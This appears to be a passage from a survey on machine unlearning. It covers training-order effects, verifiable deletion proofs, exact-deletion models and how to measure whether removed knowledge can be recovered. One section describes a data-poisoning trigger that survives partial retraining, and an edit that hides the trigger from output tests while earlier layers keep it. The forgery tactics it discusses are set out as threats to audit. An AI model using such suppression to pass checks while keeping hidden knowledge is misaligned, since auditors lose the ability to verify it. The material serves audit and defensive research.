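The matrix $X_U^\top X_U$ stretches vectors along the directions that the forget set's inputs span and maps vectors orthogonal to them to zero. So the part of the gap that lies along those directions grows at every step, and the rest stays unchanged.

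To turn this into a statement about behaviour, the theorem uses the average squared difference $d_t$ between the two models' predictions on $m$ test inputs. After some number of steps $t_0$,

$$d_t \ge \frac{\sigma^2\,\lVert P\Delta_0\rVert^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

Here $P\Delta_0$ is the part of the initial gap that lies along the forget set's directions, $\sigma$ measures how visible such differences are on the test inputs, and $\rho$ is a growth rate that depends on $\eta$ and the forget set. All three are positive with probability one if the data come from continuous distributions, the forget set's inputs are linearly independent, and there are at least $k$ test inputs. With $\rho = 0.1$, the bound grows by 21% per step and about 14,000-fold in 50 steps.

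Suppose a model is retrain equivalent if its average squared difference from the retrained model is at most $\varepsilon$. If two models both meet this standard, the average squared difference between them is at most $4\varepsilon$. Once $d_t$ exceeds $4\varepsilon$, at least one of the two models does not meet the standard.

The corollary compares both unlearned models with a single retrained model. This is correct when the forget set is a whole stage, since deleting it leaves the same data whichever order the stages were in. If the company deletes only part of a stage, data from both stages remains, and retraining in the two orders gives two different targets, so the unlearned models should differ somewhat. But the distance between the targets is fixed while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing, so the conclusion still holds for long enough runs.

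But a long run of gradient ascent on a squared loss would carry even a single model away from any target. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the same behaviour in language models, where ascent may briefly bring the model closer to the retrained one before its output turns to gibberish. In practice, companies would stop early, and the theorem does not guarantee failure in the first few steps.

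The theorem also covers only gradient ascent, although the definition of a local method is much broader. The two models have different weights, so a more sophisticated rule might infer the training order from them and adjust its update. Some evidence suggests that language models keep such information. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six datasets in turn, each about different people under invented names. Using the model's internal activations, a simple classifier could distinguish names in the first dataset from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names it had not seen before. After the model was trained for 30 more passes through all the data mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the classifier needed examples whose training stage was already known, which an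 outsider with only the finished model would not have.

Sometimes the final weights don't determine what retraining would produce. In the toy model, training on 1 and then 3 gives 1.75, but so does training on 3 and then 2. Retraining without the 3 gives 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so no method that receives only the weight 1.75 and a request to delete 3 can be right in both cases. Radić and colleagues used this kind of collision to derive their lower bounds. They point out that such methods can still be useful. A method may succeed because the deletion is easy, because the model is stable around its current weights, or because something else substitutes for the missing data.

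### Experiments with language models

To see whether training order matters within a few steps, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 and 14 billion weights. Each went through four stages:

- 4,000 examples of following instructions
- 4,000 questions and answers about TOFU's fictitious authors
- 8,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K
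- 4,500 refusals to answer unsafe questions

The forget set consisted of the refusals, which were the first, second, third or last stage of training. The other three stages kept their order, so all four versions of a model had the same retrained target. Applying three unlearning methods to each version gave 60 unlearned models.

After one pass through the forget set, the results varied widely with training order. The forget score measures how far the average log-probability of "Sorry, I can not assist you" and 20 similar phrases fell. For Llama 3.1 8B under gradient ascent, the score was 14.9 when the refusals came first in training, 7.2 when they came second, 8.2 when third and 2.9 when last. Side effects also varied, and for Qwen2.5 14B the change in accuracy on the mathematics problems ranged from a gain of 6 percentage points to a loss of 23.

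In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method in Yu and colleagues' results, forgetting was slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. They call this the recency effect and suggest that it may come from the learning rate, which usually falls towards the end of each stage and could leave the model especially well fitted to the last thing it learned. The effect persisted under a second learning-rate schedule, but that schedule also lowers the rate at the end, so the result doesn't settle whether the falling rate is the cause.

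The versions of a model also started from different points, since the effects of an early training stage had more time to fade. That can't be the whole explanation, because in two of the Llama models, versions with almost identical initial predictions on both forgotten and retained questions still diverged during unlearning. Random variation is a more serious concern. Most results come from a single run, because fine-tuning one 14-billion-weight model took a day on four NVIDIA H100 processors. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random seeds only for the smallest Qwen model, where the uncertainty was small in the first few steps and then grew steadily.

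A smaller experiment tested whether unlearning one wording of an answer also suppresses another. Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 40 unsafe requests, each with a refusal and two differently worded openings of a compliant answer, and then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the two wordings. In four of the six possible training orders, only the targeted wording became less likely. In the other two, where the model had learned the targeted wording first, both wordings became less likely than the refusal. With one model and 40 requests, this is only suggestive. If it holds, whether unlearning Marta's page also suppressed other ways of stating her date of birth could depend on when the company had trained on it.

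None of these experiments measured how far the unlearned models were from a retrained one. Yu and colleagues argue that they didn't need to, since models that have diverged from each other can't all match the same target. That is true for an exact match, but to judge an approximate one we would also need to know how much retrained models differ among themselves, and Yang and Yeung found that they can differ a lot. The differences between training orders look too large for this variation to explain them all, but nobody has compared the two for these models.

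Different unlearning methods react differently to the same training order, so Yu and colleagues consider it unfair to rank them on a benchmark without accounting for that order. A method that looks best on a model that learned the forget set last might lose to another on a model that learned it first. According to *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025), how well a model unlearns a fact also depends on how varied the paraphrases of it were in training.

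### Giving up one of three goals

Yu and colleagues describe an "impossibility triangle" for models trained in stages. An unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: working without knowledge of the training history, matching the retrained model, and being local. They prove this for gradient ascent in linear models and support it with experiments on two more methods. Extending the claim to every local method goes further than their theorem, though the collision at 1.75 shows why no method could have all three properties in every case. They exclude methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training, and certified methods that rely on greater access or stronger assumptions.

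A company that wants to use the training history needs records of it. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) uses a checkpoint saved before the model saw the forget set. The method fine-tunes the checkpoint on the forget set, records how the weights change, and subtracts a multiple α of that change from the finished model. In the toy model, if the 3 came last, the checkpoint is 0.5 and training on the 3 moves it to 1.75. Subtracting the whole change of 1.25 (α = 1) from the finished weight gives 0.5, the retrained weight. If the 3 came first, the checkpoint is 0 and the change is 1.5, but the company must subtract only half of it (α = 0.5), because the later step halved its effect. A checkpoint therefore helps, but the right α still depends on the training that followed the forget set.

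On benchmarks, this method often came closer to retrained models than competing methods did. Checkpoints from hundreds of billions of tokens before the forget set still worked, though closer ones worked better. The method requires storing checkpoints and an index of when the model trained on each document. Many developers already keep checkpoints, but few could say when their model first trained on Marta's page. For models trained one task at a time with a known update rule, *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) derives certified guarantees.

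Giving up locality requires retained data, and the amount needed tends to grow with the variety of the training data. The company may also no longer have the retained data. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* presents a method intended to work without access to them, by estimating the curvature of the loss on the retained data.

An unlearning method can use the retained data and still move a model away from the retrained one. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that combine gradient descent on the retain set with gradient ascent on the forget set. In a simple form of logistic regression, the final weight on a feature rises with the share of examples that support it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 retained examples support a feature, as do 5 of 100 examples in the forget set. The share is 9.5% in the full data and 10% in the retained data,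 so retraining would slightly raise the weight. The combined method subtracts the forget set's share from the retain set's, which lowers the weight toward the value that a 5% share would give. The weight moves away from its retrained value from the first step, so leaving it unchanged would have been more accurate.

Their experiments with image classifiers compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones for each setting. Most runs either barely changed the original model or badly damaged it. On one forget set, some runs of the combined method improved unlearning without breaking the model, but they needed about a quarter of the computation of full retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

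The remaining option is to judge unlearning by its practical effects instead of by retrain equivalence. Yu and colleagues regard this as reasonable when the training history is unavailable. The company then needs another definition of success, and a weak one could make almost any method look good. Yoon and colleagues would keep retraining as the standard, even though a match with it is hard to measure. In their example, a model learns general mathematical skill from a set of worked problems. Suppressing those problems leaves the skill in place, while retraining without them would remove it.

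### Missing the target without keeping the knowledge

A model can fail retrain equivalence by forgetting too much, so these failures don't necessarily mean that the knowledge is still there. In the toy model, the second model ended at −0.5, further from the forgotten 3 than the retrained model, which never saw the 3 and would be at 0.5.

The same can happen in real classifiers. If a company deletes a random sample of its training images, a retrained model should recognise them about as well as new images. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that for 1,000 deleted images, the chance that the model's accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on new images by 5 percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. A method that drives accuracy on the deleted images to zero therefore produces a model far from the retrained one, even though it doesn't appear to have kept too much knowledge of those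 images.

An unlearned model can also fail to match a retrained one because it lacks a feature that retraining would have taught it. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, construct data in which an easy shortcut predicts the right label everywhere. A subtler pattern predicts the right label in the retain set but the wrong one in the forget set, and they scale the inputs so that the pattern's effects in the two sets cancel. A network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut, while one trained without the forget set, which can be an arbitrarily small part of the data, comes to rely mainly on the pattern. An unlearning method would therefore have to teach the original network the pattern to match retraining. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance between the shortcut and the pattern, but can take almost as long as retraining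 from scratch, and training on random labels for the forget set never reaches it.

Dolgova and colleagues then used eight unlearning methods to remove 20% of the training images from a small image model. They froze each model's internal features and trained a new final layer to recognise flowers. The retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy and the original 89.7%, while the unlearned models ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%. The best unlearned model's features were about as far from the retrained model's as the original model's were. Scoring close to the retrained model on a test like this is weak evidence that a method removed anything.

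Conversely, a model can match retraining perfectly and still contain the information, as with Marta's phone number. The theorem about training order concerns the distance to a particular reference model, which can be large whether or not an attacker can recover her date of birth. The theorem therefore does not directly support the inherency position.

### When retraining exposes other people

Matching a retrained model is hard, and *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that it can also be the wrong goal, because a successful match may reveal the data of people who never asked for a deletion.

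Suppose five employees earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand, and their company publishes the median, 50. Alice, who earns 70, has her record deleted. The company recalculates from the remaining four salaries, using the lower of the two middle values, and publishes 40, which is another employee's salary. Alice could not have learned that salary without deleting her record, even though the company did exactly what retraining requires.

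An exact median reveals someone's salary even before any deletion, so the leak could be due to the median rather than the deletions. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct a task that a company can perform once with differential privacy, but not repeatedly as records are deleted. The company publishes approximate answers to a batch of counting questions about its records, such as how many people have some combination of traits. The number of placeholder records determines which batch it answers. One batch reveals little about anyone, but an attacker who owns the placeholders can delete them one by one, forcing the company to answer new batches as their number falls. Together, the answers let the attacker reconstruct almost the entire dataset.

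The number of records the attacker must own grows with the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. If the single release has a stricter privacy guarantee, the attacker needs more records. The attack works against any algorithm that gives the answers retraining would have to give. Retraining itself satisfies (ε, δ)-certified unlearning, so that definition doesn't rule out the attack. However, the task is artificial, and the result doesn't show that retraining a language model would expose anyone on this scale.

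Chourasia and Shah (2022) had already raised a related objection in *Forget Unlearning*, about the privacy of people who delete their data. Suppose someone reads Alice's public message and requests Bob's deletion if it mentions Bob, and Charlie's if it doesn't. Even after the company deletes Alice's record and retrains, the absence of Bob's or Charlie's record still carries information about what she wrote.

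Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects the people whose data remain. Let $A(D)$ be the first output the company publishes from its dataset $D$, and let $y_1,\dots,y_k$ be the records it later deletes. The company's algorithm is *undeleted-safe* if there is a simulator, a program that sees only the first output and the deleted records, satisfying

$$\mathrm{Sim}(A(D), y_1,\dots,y_k) \approx \big(A(D),\ A(D,y_1),\ \dots,\ A(D,y_1,\dots,y_k)\big)$$

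The right-hand side is everything the company publishes over time, and the middle sign means the two sides have similar distributions. If a simulator can produce the whole sequence without the remaining data, an attacker can't learn anything further about those data from the later outputs. Stronger versions let the attacker choose deletions after seeing earlier outputs.

A published total passes the test because anyone can subtract a deleted value from it, but the exact median fails. A company could instead add random noise to the total once, publish the result, and then subtract deleted values exactly. This protects everyone who remains without adding more noise at each deletion.

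The definition doesn't protect Alice herself, since the change in the total reveals her value. Cohen and colleagues accept this because she can weigh the risk before asking. The definition also doesn't require the company to delete anything. A company that publishes one model and ignores every later request is perfectly undeleted-safe, because its outputs never change. Marta would therefore need a separate guarantee that the company had removed her page.

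## Certifying the unlearning procedure instead of the weights

Marta could get that guarantee from evidence about how the company produced its model. Thudi and colleagues had called for such evidence but didn't specify what form it should take. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a formal security definition, which requires a possibly dishonest company to prove that it ran an agreed unlearning program on an agreed dataset.

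### What a certificate has to bind together

Before training, the company publishes a *commitment* to its dataset, which is a short string computed from the data, usually with a hash function. The string doesn't reveal the data, but the company can't swap in another dataset later, because nobody can feasibly find a second one that gives the same string. The company also commits to the starting weights, the training program and the source of its random choices. It then trains the model and commits to the resulting weights.

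The certificate has several parts, each of which prevents a different kind of cheating. When Marta's request arrives, the company runs the agreed unlearning program and commits to the new dataset and the new weights. It also produces a proof that the program turns the committed inputs into the committed outputs, and an auditor checks this proof against the published strings. Marta also gets a proof that the new dataset does not contain her record.

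| If the certificate leaves out | The company could |
|---|---|
| The dataset | Train on data that still include the page and show the auditor a different list |
| The deletion request | Delete some other record |
| The algorithm | Run a program that barely changes the model |
| The randomness | Pick minibatches that imitate the page's effect |
| The resulting weights | Unlearn the page from one model and keep another in service |

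Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Proof of Unlearning*, add that the certificate must cover the model from before the deletion. Otherwise the company could build a decoy model trained without Marta's page, "delete" the page from the decoy, and keep serving the real model. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that a single proof isn't enough either, because the company could put the page back at the next update. Their design requires a proof for every later update and keeps a permanent list of deleted records in a chain of hashes, in which each entry depends on all the earlier ones.

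Proving that a company ran an unlearning program doesn't guarantee that the program works. Eisenhofer and colleagues allow approximate methods, including gradient ascent and *amnesiac unlearning*, which subtracts the updates that the deleted example originally produced. In the one-weight model, this subtracts too much if the 3 came first, because the later step has already halved its effect. The company could prove that it had done this subtraction, and the model would still be wrong.

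### Recomputing the training run

The simplest way to check a computation is to repeat it. In a protocol called *proof of learning*, an auditor does this using a training record. For a deletion, the company reruns training without Marta's page, and the auditor repeats that run.

In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) built a system of this kind for language models. During training, it records each minibatch's examples and their order, along with the random seed, the learning rate and the update the minibatch contributes to. Apart from the list of examples, this takes 32 bytes per minibatch. To delete a page, the company returns to the last checkpoint before training first used the page and replays the training from there. The replay replaces each appearance of the page with a dummy text that has zero weight, so all the other examples keep their places. The loss is a sum over examples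 because an average over fewer examples would rescale the contributions of those that remain.

Abdullah X compared these replays with separate reference runs. In one test, the request covered a random 5% of the examples used to continue training the language model Pythia 2.8B. All 2.8 billion weights matched bit for bit, as did the optimizer's internal state. A replay of Llama 3.2 1B's training without 400 of TOFU's 4,000 examples also matched exactly.

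These replays reproduce one version of "training without the page". A company could instead close the gaps and move the later examples up, which gave different weights in all four tests on a smaller model. There also has to be a rule for minibatches left empty, because the AdamW optimizer can change the weights even when the gradient is zero. The company and the auditor therefore have to agree beforehand which version counts. Keeping the remaining examples in place helps the auditor, because a company that committed to the full plan before training cannot later pick minibatches that imitate the page.

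Replay can take a lot of computation. If training used a page once, at a random point, the company has to replay half the run on average. With nine such pages, the earliest comes about a tenth of the way through on average, so the company has to replay about 90%. If training made 20 passes through the data, even a single page first appears in the first twentieth of the run, so the company has to replay nearly all of it. The company also needs the plan and a clean checkpoint, and it can't reconstruct either if nobody recorded the run. The auditor needs matching hardware and access to the company's data and weights, which many companies would refuse to give.

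### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proof

A company can keep its data private by training inside protected hardware. Weng and colleagues use Intel's SGX, which sets aside a region of memory (an enclave) that other software on the machine cannot alter. The processor signs a statement identifying the code that ran there. In the setup phase, the enclave stores a fingerprint of every training example, trains the model and signs the result. In the deletion phase, it removes the fingerprint of Marta's page, discards the parts of the model that the page influenced and retrains them. The training code accepts only examples whose fingerprints are still stored. A second enclave can check that later predictions come from the retrained model.

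The test used a two-layer network and 56,073 shopping records. The common version of SGX gave programs only about 94 megabytes of protected memory, and Weng and colleagues left graphics processors to later work. NVIDIA has since added a protected mode to its data-centre chips, starting with the H100, so memory is less of an obstacle. Marta would still have to trust the manufacturer. The design also does not address side-channel attacks, in which an attacker steals an enclave's secret keys by observing how it runs.

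A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust the hardware. It convinces an auditor that a computation is correct without revealing the private inputs, which here are the data and the weights. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, use such proofs for retraining. Their dataset commitment never changes. Instead, the company commits to a mask with one bit $b_i$ for each example, and if $g_i$ is the gradient on example $i$, training uses the average

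$$\frac{1}{\sum_i b_i}\sum_i b_i\,g_i$$

Setting Marta's bit to 0 removes her page from every update. At each later request, the company combines the new mask with the old one so that a 0 can never turn back into a 1. The company can't add new examples, and outsiders can't see which records it has deleted, or how many. One drawback is that the company apparently has to keep Marta's page, because every new proof refers to the original dataset. The replay method, by contrast, works from a copy of the data without her page.

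Thudi and colleagues warned that a company could forge unlearning even with correct arithmetic, by actually training on substitute minibatches chosen with its old record. zkUnlearner instead chooses the minibatches with a *verifiable random function*, which combines the company's secret key with an input to produce a random-looking number and a proof that the company computed it correctly. With 256 examples, one deletion and minibatches of ten, a company that chooses freely has about $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ options at each step. With zkUnlearner, the function determines what goes into each of the 26 minibatches per pass. This works only if the company can't try many keys or inputs and keep the run it likes best. Wang and colleagues also leave open how likely a random minibatch is to match by chance.

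Random selection doesn't help when the data contain a near-copy of the deleted page. The company must then prove, for every example in a minibatch, whether its gradient lies within a set distance of the deleted page's gradient. Wang and colleagues don't settle what should happen to flagged examples. Deleting them could infringe other contributors' rights, and people could abuse a deletion rule to get legitimate data removed. A flagged example isn't evidence of cheating, because a company that retrained honestly would also use the near-copy.

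They proved a single training step on 50 examples, for a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs. After 8.9 seconds of setup, the 192-byte proof took 0.94 seconds to produce and 0.2 seconds to check. The mask added only 0.17% to the size of the computation. Checking time and proof length stay the same for longer runs, but the time to produce the proof grows with the number of steps. Proving a run of 12,000 steps, as in Kong and colleagues' MNIST experiments, would take about three hours even for this tiny network.

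### Models built so that deletion is exact

Proving that a model was retrained doesn't reduce the computation required, so other researchers have changed the model to limit how much training must be repeated. SISA, on which Weng and colleagues built their system, divides each shard of the data into slices and saves the model after training on each one. If Marta's page is in the fifth of six slices, the company reloads the model saved after the fourth and retrains on the last two without the page. Weng and colleagues cite speed-ups of 2.45 to 4.63 times over full retraining. Newer systems that Abdullah X lists confine private data to small add-on modules or separately tuned prompts. The underlying model doesn't change, so exact deletion covers only the data used to adapt it.

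Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, build image classifiers in which every weight follows from an exact formula. Filters that they designed before looking at any data turn each image into a list of numbers $\phi_i$. The only fitted weights, $W$, convert these numbers into class scores, and they come from ridge regression:

$$G = \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad B = \sum_i \phi_i y_i^\top, \qquad W = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}B$$

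Here $y_i$ is the correct label and λ is a setting that keeps the weights small. The data affect $W$ only through the two sums, so the company deletes an example by subtracting its terms and solving again. Suppose there are three images, each with a single feature. The features are 1, 2 and 1, the labels are 1, 2 and 4, and λ is 1. Then $G$ is 6, $B$ is 9 and $W$ is 9/7. Deleting the last example leaves $G = 5$ and $B = 5$, so $W$ becomes 5/6, exactly what the company would get by fitting only the first two.

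The full pipeline is harder to reverse because it also picks λ by comparing several values, and adds unlabelled images using the model's own predictions as labels. A deletion might flip one of these choices and so change everything that follows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a bound to find the predictions that might flip. If a deletion changes the weights by $\Delta$, one class's lead over another on an image can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\phi\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$. Predictions with a larger lead can't flip, so the company rechecks only the rest. They prove that the result equals retraining for every possible request, and it matched, up to rounding, in all 2,400 requests they tried.

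This guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. With hand-designed filters, the model classified only 49% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and training it on its own predictions lowered that to 45.5%. With features from a large pretrained network, accuracy rose to 98%, but the guarantee then covers only the data used after pretraining. Refitting the final layer after a deletion was 52 to 193 times faster than fitting it from scratch, compared with 4 to 14 times for SISA. On datasets with 100 or 200 classes, deleting a labelled example from the whole pipeline was only about three times faster than rerunning it, and the stored features occupied up to 1.14 gigabytes.

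Exact deletion doesn't hide who asked for it. Someone with copies of the model from before and after a batch of deletions can test whether a particular record was in the batch. The test ranked a deleted record above a comparison record 89% to 98% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Ordinary networks have no such formula, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score based on a network's outputs can show that data are gone from it. For any model, they can construct another that has identical outputs and also contains all the original's internal features, attached through zero-weight connections.

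They then found a less contrived case. They altered 1% of a classifier's training images so that a visual trigger would make it give a label the attacker chose, and assumed the owner had identified only a tenth of the altered images. Retraining without that tenth left the attack working 76% to 100% of the time, because the model still learned the trigger from the rest. Next they edited a single layer, removing the directions in which the known altered images differed most from clean ones. The attack then worked only 1.5% to 7.8% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

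This edit would have passed an output test, but the earlier layers still carried the trigger. When the edit was in the last layer, one training step on 120 clean and 8 altered images brought the attack's success rate back to between 76% and 100%. The same step on a clean model left the rate at 1% to 2%, so the edited model hadn't relearned the trigger from those few images alone. The edit used no gradient steps, so methods that aren't gradient-based can also suppress information without removing it.

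### Costs at the scale of language models

The usual objection to certified procedures is that they require too much computation for large language models. For cryptographic proofs of training, this is clearly true today. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the same number of steps would take more than 400 years for a model the size of OPEN-1B. More machines and better methods would reduce that time, but the reduction needed is very large.

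Liang and colleagues report much shorter times for their own system, 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They added these up from timings of separate operations, and the proof covers only the finished model's loss on a chosen text, not the training run or its data. The company commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the text, so it can't adjust the model in response. An auditor could measure the loss on Marta's page this way without seeing the weights, but the result would be open to the same doubts as any other output test.

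The objection is weaker against replay. Abdullah X's experiments reached 2.8 billion weights, although each ran on a single graphics processor and covered only data from continued training. With software like that used for OPEN-1B, an auditor could repeat the steps of a full training run. This would still cost roughly as much as another run, which is far too much for each request. A company could instead collect requests and leave those pages out of the next model it already planned to train, paying extra only for the records and the check. Marta would have to wait for that model, and the company would have to retire the old one.

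### What a valid proof leaves out

All these proofs start from a commitment, and none covers what the company did before it. If the starting weights came from a model that had already learned Marta's page, the company could correctly prove every later step, and the model could still contain her date of birth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' more accurate classifiers have this gap, because their guarantee doesn't cover the images used in pretraining. The same gap exists if a company used an older model to write some of its new training text.

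The proofs also track individual records, and the same information can appear in more than one. Eisenhofer and colleagues give each record a unique identifier, so a dishonest company could enter Marta's page again under an invented user's name. They suggest a public log of everything the company adds, but concede that an honest user might have submitted the same data. Weng and colleagues exclude copied data and copied models from their guarantee. A paraphrase has a different hash from the original and would pass as an unrelated document.

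Even an honest company may not know which records to delete, because preparing text for training usually strips out the names of its authors. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents a tool that keeps those names. It stores a hash of each training record with links to its source and authors, and counts the tokens from each document so that the company can still find that document's tokens after packing all the text into one file. On 219,555 Chinese Wikipedia pages containing 712 million tokens, the tool found one contributor's material in 69 milliseconds. Tracking slowed data processing by 1.3% to 4.0% in one framework and by 2.1% to 19.0% in another.

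In a sample of 10,000 pages, one contributor had worked on 99. Without such a tool, the company would have had to discard the whole sample to remove that contributor's work, about 101 times as many pages as necessary. For a bot that had edited 7,953 of the pages, it would have discarded only 1.3 times as many as necessary. Every page either of them had edited also had other authors, so honouring one person's request would delete other people's work. A company can't add the tool to a dataset it has already processed.

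Finding the right records didn't ensure that unlearning worked. Xue trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on questions about 10,000 of the pages, then used NPO to unlearn the records of three contributors, one at a time. Given part of an answer as a prompt, the model could still reconstruct 50% to 88% of the answers it was supposed to forget. The knowledge may have spread beyond the individual records, or the unlearning may have been too weak, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

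OriginBlame also searches by author, but Marta is concerned about what documents reveal about her. A search for her name would miss the newsletter and the directory because other people wrote them. Even with a flawless proof of retraining, the model could still learn her phone number from those documents.

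## Defining removal by what can be recovered from the weights

Whether anyone can get Marta's details out of the model depends on the weights now in use, whatever a proof establishes about the training data. It also depends on who is trying to extract the details and what resources they have.

### Recoverability as a measurement

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a class of attacks, such as all fine-tuning runs on a given set of documents, and let $B$ be a budget, such as 1,000 training steps. An attack $A$ turns the final weights θ into an attacked model $A(\theta)$, which then answers questions about the target knowledge. Recoverability is the best score that any affordable attack achieves:

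$$\mathrm{Rec}(\theta;\mathcal{A},B)=\max_{A\in\mathcal{A},\ \mathrm{cost}(A)\le B}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{score}(A(\theta))\big]$$

The expectation averages over the attack's random choices. A high score alone is weak evidence that θ retained the knowledge, because the attack may have taught it the material. The baseline is therefore $\theta_0$, a similar model that never had the knowledge. The knowledge is gone, relative to $\mathcal{A}$ and $B$, if θ scores no higher than $\theta_0$, allowing for the usual variation between training runs.

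One can also fix the score and count the steps the fastest attack needs to reach it. The table does this with invented numbers for a multiple-choice biology test where guessing scores 25% and the attacker's target is 60%.

| Model (invented figures) | Score before the attack | Steps to 60%, low learning rate | Steps to 60%, high learning rate | Fastest attack, relative to the filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
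| Suppressed: learned the topic, then unlearned it | 25% | 400 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Filtered: trained on everything except the topic | 25% | 2,000 | 800 | 1 |
| New learner: random starting weights | 25% | More than 10,000 | 6,000 | 7.5 |

All three models appear to have equally little knowledge of biology before the attack. A budget of 100 steps separates the suppressed model from the filtered one, but at 20 steps the attack fails on both, and at 1,000 it succeeds on both. The choice of comparison matters as much. Compared with an untrained model, which must learn language before it can learn biology, the filtered model would get a ratio of 0.13 and seem to have kept knowledge it never had.

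The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an older ratio of this kind, the Anamnesis Index. Values near 1 indicate effective unlearning, and much lower values suggest that information remains. Deeb and Roger object that relearning times usually lack a reliable baseline, and that some methods are designed to slow fine-tuning without removing anything.

Their own test avoids teaching the model the answers it is scored on. They fine-tune the model on 628 facts it should have forgotten, then score it on 157 others that nobody could work out from the first group. In Marta's case, the attacker would fine-tune on the birth dates of other people whose pages the company had unlearned, then ask for hers. Other people's birth dates carry no information about Marta's, so if this works reliably, the dates must come from the weights.

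### Why the history of the weights drops out

Suppose two companies have the same weights θ, but only one trained on Marta's page. An attack uses the weights, the attacker's own data and some random choices, none of which differ between the two companies. Each attack therefore produces the same distribution of attacked models for both companies, so its expected score is the same, and so is the best score over the whole class of attacks. Identical weights have identical recoverability under the same attacks, and a forged training record cannot change it.

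An auditor who holds only the final weights therefore has everything needed to measure recoverability, but can learn little from them about non-use. The condition "under the same attacks" excludes some cases, such as an attacker who kept a copy of the model from before the deletion. That copy is an extra input, so this attacker belongs in a different class.

Using a comparison model makes the definition depend partly on training history again. If only one of the companies kept the club newsletter, recovering Marta's phone number in 40 steps would count as correct unlearning at that company and as suppression at the other. Marta wants the number gone, so she has reason to care about the 40 steps and not about the ratio.

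Identical outputs are not enough to show that knowledge has been removed. In a relearning experiment, Lee and colleagues compared two models that gave almost the same outputs but had different weights. The model that had once learned Korean, the unwanted material, learned it faster than the other at every learning rate they tried.

### What a failed attack is worth

Recoverability is the highest score that any attack in a given class can achieve. An auditor can try only some of those attacks, so the best score they find is a lower bound on recoverability. One successful attack refutes a claim of removal if the attack did not supply the knowledge itself and fails on a model that never had it. When an attack fails, a different attack or a larger budget might still recover the knowledge.

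Small changes to an attack can reverse its result. *Distance Is Not Enough* tried several optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, on the same unlearned models. Plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any model in one pass through the data. An auditor who stopped there would have passed every unlearning method, although the common AdamW optimizer did recover knowledge. With enough passes, attacks recovered the knowledge whichever unlearning method had been used. The ranking of the methods varied less across attacks than the amount of knowledge recovered, and the same method resisted best in all eight attack variants that worked.

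*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* attacks each model by fine-tuning it on 50 documents from the forget set for at most 500 steps, adjusting only small add-on matrices. The paper acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, so it claims only to rank the models under these limits.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports two attacks on the same edited model that gave opposite impressions of whether a secret had been removed. Fine-tuning on background text that never mentioned the secret left its probability below 0.3% for 50 steps, much like a network with random weights. Training on the secret itself brought it back in one to three steps, depending on which part of the model the researchers had edited. Because the second attack includes the secret in its training data, its speed should be compared with that of the same attack on a model that never knew the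 secret. A simple classifier applied to the edited model's internal activations still detected the memorised material perfectly, which is hard to explain if the edit had removed it.

### Reading the knowledge in a very small network

Someone who could read a network's knowledge directly from its weights would not have to guess which attack to try. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, did this with networks of only two layers. A typical network receives 16 true-or-false inputs, divided into four groups of four, and outputs whether all the inputs in at least one group are true. Each group, or *clause*, stands for one piece of knowledge.

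After training, some of the network's internal units have clearly positive weights on the four inputs of one clause, so a person can see the clause in the weights. Other units cancel false alarms. Kodama and colleagues then erased a clause with three methods, tuned so that the network stopped recognising it but still recognised the others. The methods were gradient ascent, task-vector negation and distillation, in which a network with random starting weights learned to imitate the original on data without the target clause.

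They measured how far the weights for the erased clause had turned, using cosine distance, which is 0 when two directions are the same and 1 when they are at right angles. They also fine-tuned each network until it recognised the clause 80% of the time. The table gives results for clauses that share no inputs.

| Method | Cosine distance from the original | Median epochs to recover, training on the erased clause | Median epochs to recover, training only on other clauses | Runs with no recovery in 60 epochs, other clauses only |
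|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 37 | 54% |
| Task-vector negation | 0.004 | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | – | 100% |

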